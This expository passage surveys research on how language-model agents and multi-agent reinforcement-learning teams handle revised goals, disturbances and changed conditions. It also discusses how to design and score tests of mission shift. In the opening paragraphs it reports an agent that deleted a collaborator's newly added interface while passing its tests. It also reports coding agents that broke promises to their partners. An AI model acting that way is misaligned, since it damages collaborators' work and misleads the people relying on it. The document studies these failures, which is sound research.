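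A revised goal was only one of 12 kinds of change in that test, which also included new edits by collaborators and tools that stopped working. The changed continuations had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent had looked up the current state again, so part of the drop reflects a stricter standard. Some of those checks caught real damage. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but had deleted an interface that a collaborator added during the work, much like an agent that completes its main task but forgets the route restriction.

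Outdated instructions can lower an agent's performance even before it has done any work. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which a user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when given the final requirements directly, but 18.4% when it had to work them out from the hardest conversations. The other seven models also did much worse with these conversations.

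Long conversations alone don't explain this. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in a long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 in a conversation of the same length in which the user revised the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports the same pattern. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that even a proposal the user ends up rejecting can derail a model.

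Revising the objective doesn't always worsen an agent's results. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on website tasks such as finding a flight. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, it compared giving the requirements gradually with giving them all at the start. Gradual delivery improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left 40% unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol did better with gradual delivery, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse. The earlier requirements stayed valid in these tasks, so the agents had little to unlearn.

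The web agents' first reaction to a revision was a poor predictor of how well they carried it out, much as an acknowledgment is in Strategic World. Depending on the model, that reaction was appropriate about 67% to 69% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied an average of 67.7% of the revised requirements when it reacted appropriately and 62.8% when it didn't.

### What to keep and what to discard

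One remedy is to restate the current goal in full, so that the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it from a series of corrections. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rewriting the instructions after each revision raised the score from 0.647 to 0.718 and reduced the number of steps. When they also restarted the browser, the score fell to 0.525, because the agent lost useful progress and had to repeat it.

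Stating the goal clearly may not be enough if the old conversation remains in the agent's context. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used a separate model to track which requirements still applied, which raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying the correct final requirements raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. Huang and colleagues found that, in four of the five systems they tested, deleting the dialogue from before the change helped more than announcing the change or refreshing the agent's information. However, deleting the web agent's history without rewriting its instructions did not change its score.

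Some effects of the old goal are outside the agent's memory. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by how easily an agent can undo them. An agent can delete a file it has just created. It can't unsend an email, but it can send a correction, and it may be able to cancel a booking for a fee. A settled payment may be impossible to undo or correct. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new goal, no planner can satisfy that goal completely.

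An agent that expects revisions should leave irreversible steps until late. When a revision arrives, Zhai and colleagues have the agent go back to just before the earliest costly action that conflicts with it. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, this matched the quality of starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. Strategic World doesn't include conflicts between earlier actions and a revised objective, because repairing a pipe never prevents a delivery.

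### Delegated tasks and teammates

An agent that delegates part of its work may pass on conclusions it has since corrected. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this in *The Delegation Danger Band* with small models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each sub-agent received enough evidence to solve its task. Some also received the parent agent's current conclusion, either alone or with up to 32 copies of an outdated one.

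With 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did 19 percentage points worse than when it inherited nothing. Models with 4 billion parameters or more compared the two conclusions and mostly chose the current one. But when the researchers removed the current conclusion, even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models followed the outdated one at least 90% of the time, although they had enough evidence to correct it. Agent B is in a similar position because it has an old assignment and no newer notice to compare it with, but it also lacks the evidence. Across the four smaller models, accuracy was 94.8% when sub-agents inherited only the current conclusion and 73.7% when they inherited everything. The 94.8% figure is an upper limit for careful delegation, since the researchers removed the outdated conclusions themselves.

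Teams of language-model agents can struggle even when their objective is not revised. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same program. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The agents could message each other freely, but they broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. Newer models may do better, but a test of revised goals in such a team would still need a comparison with an unchanged task, like the one that exposed the small model's weakness in Strategic World.

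An agent can also know that a teammate has changed course and fail to act on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this the belief-action gap and measure it as the share of decisions in which an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but chooses an action that doesn't fit. In the cooking game Overcooked, they narrowed the gap by interrupting the agent's plan whenever its partner acted unexpectedly. This required about a tenth as many plan changes as simpler rules for deciding when to replan.

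### When nobody announces the change

Sometimes the goal stays the same but the usual way of reaching it stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group could change up to three times in a 90-turn session. The agents were not told when it changed, but calls to the wrong tools failed.

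Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that go to the working group of tools after each change. An agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25. When the second change activated a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.15, but GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns after that change and Gemini only 39%. GPT-5.5 usually called the working tools along with others, which wasted calls but still completed the task, while Gemini often left the working tools out.

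A failed tool call gives the agent a reason to try something else, whereas obsolete repair work still registers as progress. Ye found that the models didn't always use that information unless told how. An instruction to reuse the last tool that worked, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It raised Gemini's score only from 0.25 to 0.32, and a fourth model, MiMo-V2.5, improved only from 0.13 to 0.15.

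## What 82,620 experiments show about disturbed teams

Most of the experiments described so far disturb a team in only one or two ways, so they can't show whether a team that copes with one disturbance also copes with others. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the same trained teams through 13 kinds of disturbance. They measured robustness and resilience separately and checked how much each depends on ordinary training settings.

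### Eighteen tasks and 27 tests

The 18 tasks come from four simulators:

- *Robot hands* (six tasks). Two hands with 24 degrees of freedom each push or stack blocks, turn a cup, or throw an object from one hand to the other.
- *Quadrotors* (six tasks). Small drones fly to their goals without colliding, in some tasks among obstacles or with goals that swap during the flight.
- *Traffic* (three tasks). Signals control a 5 × 5 grid of intersections, or cars adjust their speed to follow a leader.
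- *Voltage* (three tasks). Between 6 and 38 inverters, which feed solar power into a local grid, keep its voltage within limits.

Li and colleagues describe these environments as real-world, although all the tests took place in simulation. The hands and drones are modelled on real hardware, and the voltage tasks use public data. The label fits the traffic tasks less well, because the researchers left out the only one based on a real street network, which has 28 intersections in Monaco. They excluded it because its agents differ in what they observe and do.

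The teams learned with MAPPO, HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO for agents that differ from one another) or MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. For each task, the researchers trained teams with default settings and then changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 versions with five training runs each. They froze every team and tested it in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after one. Each of the 82,620 experiments (5 × 18 × 34 × 27) is therefore one test of one trained team, which implies 3,060 trained teams (5 × 18 × 34).

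| Target | Forms of disturbance | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (6) | Random noise, the most misleading noise at each step, or noise from a trained attacker | All agents at strength 0.1, or one agent at 0.2 |
| Actions (6) | Random actions, the worst action at each step, or actions from a trained attacker | All agents at strength 0.1, or one agent at 0.2 |
| Environment (1) | Altered parameters, such as obstacle size, power demand or maximum speed | The whole team |

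For actions, a strength of 0.1 means the disturbance determines the agent's action 10% of the time. For observations, the strength limits how far noise can move a reading. The paper's appendix describes one exception, in which a trained attacker controls a single agent all the time, although the main text gives a strength of 0.2 for that case too.

### Return during a disturbance and after it

Both measures use the team's expected return. For a frozen joint policy π, they are:

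J_robust(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], starting from a normal state s₀, with disturbance u active throughout

J_resilience(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], starting from a disturbed state s_u, with no further disturbance

E is the average over disturbances and starting states, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. The sum in the second formula starts at the step when the disturbance has produced s_u.

In the warehouse, the robustness test would measure how many orders the robots pack while dust covers their lenses. The resilience test would measure how many they pack after the lenses are cleaned, starting from wherever they were when the dusty shift ended.

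This makes resilience easy to measure, but the score leaves out part of what the word usually means, including how far the team's performance fell and how long it took to return to its old level. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) instead follows a group before, during and after a disruption. It tracks how much each agent consumes, how many apples remain, how unequal the shares are and how long agents wait between meals.

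Each team also begins the resilience test in the state where its own disturbed run ended, so a team that resisted the disturbance well may get an easier start. Two teams that recover equally well may therefore get different resilience scores because one had less to recover from.

### Two pairs of quadrotors

Li and colleagues use two quadrotor tasks to show that a team can have one property without the other. (The appendix prints the two labels the wrong way round, but its descriptions are clear.)

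In the first task, each of two drones flies to its own goal. With misleading noise in their observations, both drones reach roughly the right area, but the noise keeps pushing them off the goal, so the pair isn't robust. It is resilient, because when the noise stops and the drones start again from their disturbed positions, they fly to their goals just as well as an undisturbed pair does.

In the second task, two drones must reach a shared goal among obstacles. When the researchers add more and larger obstacles, the drones still reach the goal, with minor collisions, so the pair is robust. The researchers then remove the extra obstacles and restart the drones from where that run left them. One drone accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and both struggle to settle at the goal, so the pair is not resilient.

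The second pair fails from a position close to the goal, which looks easier than the usual start. In normal episodes the drones begin farther away, so they have practised only long approaches. Li and colleagues call the underlying problem state aliasing, in which two situations look almost the same to the agent but need slightly different responses. The humanoid agents that fell when they took over from another agent's position had a similar weakness.

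The two cases support the distinction but provide little evidence about coordination, because a lone drone with noisy sensors would also drift off its goal, and one trained only on long approaches might also overshoot.

### Do better teams cope better?

Li and colleagues compared the 34 versions of each team to test whether teams with a high return in normal conditions also do well under disturbance. In general, the versions that did better in normal conditions also did better during and after a disturbance, but the link weakened as disturbances became more severe.

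Normal performance correlates less with robustness and resilience as disturbances become more severe, with severity measured as the percentage of performance lost. The paper's main figures for this result, r = 0.85 for robustness and r = 0.76 for resilience, measure how closely that weakening follows severity, not how strongly normal performance correlates with either one. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in each link that severity accounts for, about 72% for robustness and 58% for resilience.

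The correlations at mild and severe disturbance appear only as points on a graph. In altered environments, normal performance had a correlation above 0.88 with robustness and above 0.95 with resilience.

The weakening trend was also less consistent for disturbed actions (r = 0.37 for robustness, p = 0.19). It became significant (r = 0.69) only after the researchers excluded MADDPG, which withstood disturbances to a single agent's actions unusually well. Because they excluded it after seeing the results, the stronger correlation doesn't confirm the trend, though MADDPG may explain why the original correlation was weak.

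The same pattern appears in Kim and colleagues' battle simulations, which replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones. LEICA kept its lead over MAPPO when 10% or 20% of actions were replaced. At 40%, the lead disappeared, and LEICA won 30.1% of battles against familiar opponents while MAPPO won 29.4%.

One reason to be careful with the correlation is that some of the 34 versions probably learned their task poorly, and a team that never learned to stack blocks will fail with or without noise. Such teams raise the correlation, but they aren't evidence that improving an already good team makes it more robust. Policy A in the warehouse, for example, was better than policy B only while the aisle stayed clear.

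The weakening could also be partly a statistical effect of severe disturbances. If a disturbance makes every team do almost as badly as an untrained one, the remaining differences between teams are mostly chance, and nothing will predict them well. Harsh weather in the Pyrenees had a similar effect on the firefighting coordinators' scores.

Li and colleagues advise improving ordinary performance first when only small disturbances are likely, and that advice is still reasonable. For large disturbances, they recommend methods designed for robustness or resilience. They also found that robustness and resilience were only weakly related under severe disturbance, so a designer who needs both has to test both.

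### Why protection doesn't carry over

The researchers calculated how strongly a team's performance under each of the 13 disturbances correlated with its performance under the others. Correlations were higher between disturbances in the same category, such as two kinds of observation noise, than between disturbances in different categories (observations, actions and the environment). They also depended on whether a disturbance affected one agent or all of them.

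MADDPG, which trains with noise in its agents' actions, illustrates the first result. It did better than MAPPO and HAPPO when actions were disturbed but worse when observations were. Li and colleagues say MAPPO and HAPPO handle observation noise well because they have a centralised critic, a network that uses information about the whole team to judge actions during training. That can't be the full explanation, because MADDPG has a centralised critic too.

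Practice with faulty actions doesn't prepare an agent for faulty observations because the two faults leave it with different information. Suppose all six warehouse robots have wheels that slip on one move in ten. After a slip, a robot sees that it is off course and steers back. A robot trained this way learns to correct small errors by relying on its camera. Now suppose the wheels work, but one robot's camera shows every shelf half a metre too far to the left. That robot steers towards the wrong place, and its training makes it return there after every bump.

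Concentrating a fault on one agent also makes coordination harder. When all six robots slip occasionally, each is still reliable most of the time, so their usual coordination mostly works. But when one robot is wrong at every step, its teammates keep making room for moves it doesn't make. In these tests, the single agent also faced noise twice as strong, so its readings were further from anything in training.

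Li and colleagues cite two methods with this weakness. M3DDPG trains agents against small disturbances to the whole team, but they fail when a large disturbance affects one of them. EIR, introduced in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, protects agents against unreliable teammates but leaves them vulnerable to noise in their observations.

The evidence for a difference between categories is stronger than the evidence for a difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported tests use 156 and 144 correlations, so they seem to count each pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between categories would still be significant, but the difference between one agent and all would not (p would be about 0.15 for robustness and 0.07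 for resilience).

The paper also overstates the result when it calls the categories "uncorrelated". The tests show only that correlations between categories are lower than those within them, so some correlation between categories may remain. A team that does well under action noise may still be more likely than average to do well under observation noise, but its designer has to test it under both.

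Other work supports checking separately. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had already criticized existing attacks for testing only one aspect of a team each, such as its observations, actions or rewards. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that robust training has mostly used attacks that aim to lower the team's expected return, rather than attacks that disrupt how its members interact.

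*AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed language-model agents and found that the target of a disturbance mattered more than its type. Disturbances to the same target, such as the user's request, tended to harm the same tasks, with more overlap than disturbances of the same type, such as missing information. The most damaging combination of target and type depended on the benchmark. On one benchmark, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination, while on another the harm was spread across many combinations.

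### Training settings that help or harm

Researchers usually choose training settings, or hyperparameters, by how well the team performs without disturbances. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

Three common choices lowered normal performance, robustness and resilience on average:

- *Parameter sharing* gives all agents the same network.
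- *GAE* (generalised advantage estimation) judges an action by blending the rewards that followed it with the critic's predictions.
- *PopArt* rescales the critic's targets as the size of the returns changes.

Li and colleagues suggest that sharing one network makes it harder for agents to learn different roles, and that a weakness in the network affects every agent at once. They suspect that generalized advantage estimation (GAE) works less well when rewards are irregular because the critic's predictions are then less reliable.

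They also tested the three choices on standard benchmarks, using MAPPO without disturbances. The table gives the return with the default settings and with one choice switched off at a time.

| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| Four-legged body, four agents | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
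| Running body, six agents | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Parameter sharing helps in StarCraft, where units often have similar jobs, but is harmful in the simulated-body tasks, where each agent controls different joints. GAE and PopArt make almost no difference in StarCraft but are very useful in the simulated-body tasks. These results are evidence against a general rule for using any of the three.

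The paper is inconsistent about whether sharing a network helps traffic agents. The main text lists traffic among the environments where agents need different strategies and sharing hinders them. The appendix describes the traffic agents as similar and reports that sharing helps them when combined with other good settings. The final recommendation, to share a network among similar agents but not among different ones, follows the appendix.

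Some settings helped more consistently. Letting the critic learn faster than the networks that choose actions had the largest effect. More exploration during training helped MAPPO and HAPPO, probably because it took the agents through a wider range of states. Replacing the standard activation function, ReLU, with Leaky ReLU also helped on average.

However, a setting that helps when changed alone can be unhelpful when combined with others. In a regression on the best combinations of settings, switching off PopArt and speeding up the critic both contributed positively, but switching off GAE and using Leaky ReLU contributed negatively.

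Lower discount factors also did well in these combinations, mainly in the short robot-hand and voltage tasks. This fits the suspicion that part of the gain from Qu and colleagues' robust training comes from its shorter planning horizon.

### What early stopping adds

Early stopping means keeping a version of the team from before training ends. Li and colleagues tested each team at intervals and saved the version with the highest sum of normal performance, robustness and resilience. The saved version scored 2.85% higher than the final version in normal performance, 13.62% higher in robustness and 2.48% higher in resilience.

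The researchers chose the saved version using the same scores that they then reported. The final version was one of the candidates, so the chosen version could not score lower than it. A fresh set of tests would show how much of the 13.62% gain is real and how much comes from picking a lucky result.

Robustness and resilience kept changing after normal performance had levelled off, so versions of a team that look equally good in training can differ under disturbance. Similarly, the two policies in the button task performed equally well until one agent crashed.

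### How to read a gain of 52.60%

The researchers then picked the best set of settings for each task. On average, normal performance rose by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These are not percentages of the team's return. They use the formula

gain = (R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained)

where the three returns come from the team with new settings, the team with default settings and an untrained team.

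Suppose an untrained team earns a return of 20 and a team trained with default settings earns 120, so training added 100. If better settings raise the return to 172.6, the gain is 52.6% of what training added, although the return rose by only 43.8%.

Subtracting the untrained return makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare, but the result is unstable when training achieved little. If the default team earns 25 under a severe disturbance, just 5 points more than an untrained team, each further point counts as a 20% gain instead of 1%. If the default team does worse than an untrained one, the denominator is negative and an improvement appears as a loss. This may help explain why changing a single setting altered robustness by up to 1,123% in one task. The researchers limited the influence of extreme values before averaging, but a 34.78% gain in robustness and a 52.60% gain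 in normal performance still don't represent comparable amounts of return.

The averages are also too high because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. With dozens of versions to choose from, the best one will beat the default partly by chance.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the settings matter. The researchers applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a robust training method they had not used to select them. Normal performance rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96% compared with ERNIE under default settings. These were new training runs, so lucky results in the first experiment can't explain the gains. The tasks were the same, though, and a designer with a new task would still have to search for good settings.

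### Disturbances without a new mission

None of the 27 tests gives a team a new goal. The drones still have to reach their targets, and the inverters still have to control the voltage. No test adds or removes an agent, either. The study covers only three algorithms, all of which learn by adjusting policies directly, so it does not include QMIX or related algorithms.

The environment test comes closest to a mission shift. Besides physical parameters, it alters some weights in the reward, such as the penalty for a collision between drones and the reward for rotating an object. But the frozen agents get no information about the new weights, so changing a weight alone only gives the same behaviour a different score. The test also reports only the worst of 50 episodes with altered parameters, so readers can't separate the effect of the new weights from that of larger obstacles or heavier demand.

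The voltage tasks also move the permitted voltage limits, which changes what the inverters should achieve. As printed, however, the upper limit can fall anywhere from 0.705 to 1.305 and the lower limit anywhere from 0.65 to 1.25. If the researchers drew the two independently, about 41% of draws would put the upper limit below the lower one, leaving no permitted voltage. The worst of 50 episodes would then almost certainly have limits that no policy could satisfy.

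The results still show that a team that copes with faulty actions can fail with faulty observations, even when its goal stays the same. Success under either is therefore weak evidence that the team could handle a different goal. The resilience score is even less useful for this purpose, because it assumes that the disturbance ends and the team can go back to what it learned. After a mission shift, a drone that goes back to what it learned will fly to the wrong target.

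## How to design and score a test of mission shift

None of those 27 tests gave a team a new goal, so researchers have to build a separate test to find out how a team copes with one. Hu and colleagues argue that such a test should state what changes, when it changes, what adaptation the team is allowed and what counts as success. Published claims often omit some of these details. For example, a paper may report "generalisation" without making clear whether the policy worked at once, after some fine-tuning or only after retraining.

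Suppose the six warehouse robots learned to pack as many orders as possible, and the operator now wants urgent medical orders to come first. The cleanest test changes only the reward and keeps the robots, aisles, stock, sensors and starting positions the same. If the medical stock also moves to other aisles, the tester can't tell whether a drop in performance came from the new goal or the new layout.

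### Changing one component by a known amount

Wibowo and colleagues built their framework around this principle. In their experiment, a single agent on a 30 × 30 grid had to reach a target among ten obstacles while seeing only the cells around it. After 250 of 400 training episodes, they changed one component, kept the other four fixed and let the agent continue learning. The table gives their adaptation score, from 0 to 1, for three learning algorithms.

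| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on another side of the grid | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| The obstacles begin to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| The rewards change | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| The agent's view shifts by one cell | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| The agent rounds off its action values | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

DQN ranked far ahead with moving obstacles but last with the shifted view, so a researcher who tested only one of these changes would get a different ranking depending on which one they chose. With five runs per condition, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

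The reward change comes closest to a mission shift. The penalty for hitting an obstacle originally equaled that of taking 100,000 steps, and afterwards that of taking ten, so speed became far more important relative to caution. But the researchers scored the agent by its success rate both before and after the change. Success rate can't show whether the agent adopted the new priorities, so a test of mission shift has to score the agent on the new goal.

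The size of the change needs as much care as its type, because the same amount of noise can make one test much harder than another. Wibowo and colleagues collected results from earlier benchmarks in which random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut a simulated running robot's return by 84% when it affected observations, but by 34% when it affected actions. In another benchmark, two policies for a robot hand had similar success rates after a small camera change (71% and 73%), but very different rates after a large one (16% and 51%).

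It is therefore better to test several sizes of shift. In the warehouse, a medical order could count for two, five or twenty ordinary ones. At two, the old policy may still be nearly optimal, so a good result would be weak evidence of how well the team handles a real change of priorities.

### When the change comes, and who knows about it

A change in mid-shift, unlike one between shifts, also tests whether the robots can break off what they were doing under the old plan. How long the change lasts can matter too. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, attacked the images that trained agents saw in Atari games. When the attack was constant, A2C agents tended to hold up better than PPO agents. When attacks came at random moments, PPO usually had the higher forecast performance, apparently because it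 played better between attacks, but most of these differences were not significant.

The researcher must also decide whether to tell the agents about the new goal and whether they may keep learning. Each combination supports a different claim:

| | Frozen policy | Learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are told | Whether the team can already carry out the new goal | How quickly it learns a goal it knows about |
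| Agents are not told | Whether its old behaviour suits the new goal, or it can infer the goal from what it observes | How well it detects the change and learns from it |

A frozen policy can't respond to a new goal if it gets no sign of it. Running the test both with and without telling the policy the new goal shows how much of the drop in performance comes from not knowing. The same distinction applied in Strategic World, where obsolete work by an uninformed agent needed a different remedy from obsolete work by an informed one.

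The researcher should also define "frozen", because some agents adapt through memory while their networks stay fixed. Wibowo and colleagues count this as adaptation. A language-model agent adapts in the same way when it reads a new instruction. The definition should therefore state whether memory carries over from one episode to the next.

### Comparison policies and shared cases

A drop in the score is hard to interpret without other results to compare it with. A simple fixed rule shows whether the trained team now does worse than a policy that needs no training. A team trained for the new goal from the start with the same training budget shows how much is achievable. A run without the change shows what would have happened anyway, which matters most when the team is still learning. In Wibowo and colleagues' experiment, PPO's average success rate rose slightly after its view shifted, from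 0.733 to 0.756, but only because it was already improving. Without the shift, it would probably have risen further.

Every policy should face the same random cases. *Brittle by Design?* tested every policy on the same 1,000 fires in each place and compared the results fire by fire. In the Pyrenees, the Palisades coordinator led random orders by 0.008 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.022. A rough calculation from the containment rates suggests that using a separate set of fires for each policy would have made this interval nearly twice as wide. A claim about a training method also requires several teams trained separately with that method.

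Pairing runs is harder when the change comes mid-task, because two runs of the same policy may have drifted apart by then. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) solved this for single robots by replaying actions. Each of its 8,000 cases has two runs with the same task, starting state and random seed. One run continues undisturbed. In the other, the robot repeats the first run's actions exactly until its gripper first comes near a chosen object, and then something changes. The target, its destination or the camera may move; the lighting, sensor noise or visual theme may change; or clutter or an obstacle may appear.

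All fourteen policies tested did worse after the change. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it solved in the undisturbed run. Moving the target or its destination was among the most damaging changes, lowering success rates by 21.2 to 52.4 points. Letting the robots look at the scene more often didn't remove the gap. Severity also mattered, since one policy's success rate differed by 35.6 points between two versions of the camera shift.

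The results also show how two reasonable scores can disagree:

| Policy | Undisturbed success | Success after the change | Points lost | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 20.8% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 56.1% |

SmolVLA lost the fewest points of all fourteen policies but the largest share of its successes. It had few successes to lose.

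The share lost, however, can include losses due to chance. MolmoAct2 lost 1,336 cases that it had solved undisturbed, but also solved 264 that it had failed, so the outcome of some cases probably depends on luck. A policy that succeeded purely by chance in 26% of cases would fail 74% of the cases it had solved if it tried them again, with or without a change. A second undisturbed continuation with fresh randomness would show how much of SmolVLA's 56.1% is due to chance. The difference in points doesn't have this problem, because lucky gains and losses cancel out on average.

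LIBERO-MAX doesn't test mission shift, because none of its eight events changes the instruction, but its method would work for such a test. A researcher could replay the first hour of all six warehouse robots exactly in two runs, then announce the medical priority in only one of them.

### Checking that the task needs a team

A team can pass a test without coordinating if the task doesn't require it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues examined this in 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites. They trained teams with the algorithms IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, ten times each. They then asked four questions about the trained teams:

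- *Does memory help?* Teams with memory must score significantly higher than matching teams without it, and their actions must depend on the past.
- *Does a teammate's information matter?* What one agent has seen and done must help to predict another's action, beyond what the other agent's own experience reveals.
- *Do agents coordinate in the same moment?* Their simultaneous actions must be linked in a way that their current observations don't explain.
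- *Do agents coordinate over time?* One agent's past must help to predict another's next action, beyond the other agent's own past.

The researchers measured these links with mutual information. Because an estimate can be above zero by chance, they also computed it after shuffling each agent's actions within every episode, which destroys any real link. They required the value from the original data to exceed the average value from the shuffled data. The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion.

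| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information matters | Same moment | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (simulated bodies) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
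| Overcooked, version 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

MPE was the only benchmark where every scenario met all four criteria. Policies can therefore earn high returns on the other benchmarks without learning the kind of coordination those benchmarks were supposed to test.

The bar for the last three questions is low, because one agent under one training method is enough to pass, so zeros and small counts are more informative than large ones. Even a zero is a result about the trained teams, not the task. For example, Hanabi players have to work out their own cards from their partners' hints, but IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory in that game.

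A test that adds noise to observations can favour teams whose actions depend little on what they observe. In one MPE task, the agents' actions depended strongly on their current observations, and noise hurt them more than it hurt agents in another task who relied on their observations less. Tessera and colleagues warn that agents following fixed conventions may withstand noise but still be brittle when the task or a teammate changes, though they didn't test such changes.

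For the warehouse, a useful check would be to run the new mission with robots that ignore one another. If they score as well as the trained team, the test measures the six robots' individual performance rather than their cooperation.

### Seven scores for the same two teams

Suppose the warehouse's goal changes, and two teams keep working and learning for six hours. A team trained for the new goal from the start would earn 95 points an hour. The operator counts any hour below 30 points as a catastrophic failure and considers a team recovered once it reaches 85.5 points an hour, which is 90% of the specially trained team's score.

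| Score | Flexible team | Steady team |
|---|---|---|
| Points per hour before the change | 100 | 80 |
| Points in each hour after it | 10, 50, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 70 in every hour |
| Average return after the change | 70 | 70 |
| Worst hour | 10 | 70 |
| Share of performance kept | 70% | 87.5% |
| Regret per hour | 25 | 25 |
| Catastrophic hours | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery time | Recovers in the third hour | Doesn't recover in six hours |
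| Loss before recovery | 130 | 150 so far |

The two teams tie on the average and the regret. The steady team does better on the worst hour, the share kept and the catastrophic hours, while the flexible team does better on the two recovery scores. Which team is better depends on how long the new mission lasts. The steady team has earned more if the mission ends before the sixth hour, and the flexible team pulls ahead by 20 points an hour after that. If a single hour at 10 means a patient doesn't get a drug in time, the operator should probably choose the steady team even for a long mission.

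After a change of goal, the share kept compares different things, because the 100 and 80 points before the change measured volume and the points after it measure medical deliveries. Regret avoids this problem because it compares teams under the same goal.

The worst case and any catastrophic failures that a researcher finds also depend on how many cases they run. The worst of 10,000 cases will usually be worse than the worst of 100, so worst cases are comparable only between tests of the same size. If no catastrophic failure occurs in 1,000 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases).

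### Why 6.3% doesn't reveal brittleness

The firefighting study gives a real example of how the share kept can mislead. The next table adds the regret that *Brittle by Design?* reports, which is the gap in mean score between a policy and the best of the five policies tested in the same place.

| Policy | Contained in Palisades | Contained in the Pyrenees | Share kept | Regret in Palisades | Regret in the Pyrenees |
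|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades coordinator | 98.1% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.001 | 0.132 |
| Random orders | 87.9% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 0.112 | 0.140 |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The Palisades coordinator and random orders both keep about 6.3% of their containment rates (6.2/98.1 and 5.5/87.9). Random orders involve no training, so their whole drop after the move comes from harder fires. A coordinator whose training has become useless keeps the same share, so we can't use this share to tell a brittle policy from a harder task.

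Testing a policy trained in the new place makes it possible to separate the effect of lacking local training from the rest of the drop in performance. The Palisades coordinator's containment rate fell by 91.9 percentage points, from 98.1% in the Palisades to 6.2% in the Pyrenees. The Pyrenees coordinator contained 15.5% of the Pyrenees fires, which is 82.6 points below 98.1%, so only the remaining 9.3 points reflect the lack of local training. Regret shows the same thing. The Palisades coordinator went from almost no regret to nearly as much as random orders, whose own regret rose only slightly.

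The share of performance kept becomes absurd when a policy does better after the shift. The Pyrenees coordinator contained 15.5% of fires at home and 95.5% in Palisades, so it "kept" 616% of its performance. The C_K measure from the taxi study is also a share of earlier performance, so it has the same weakness.

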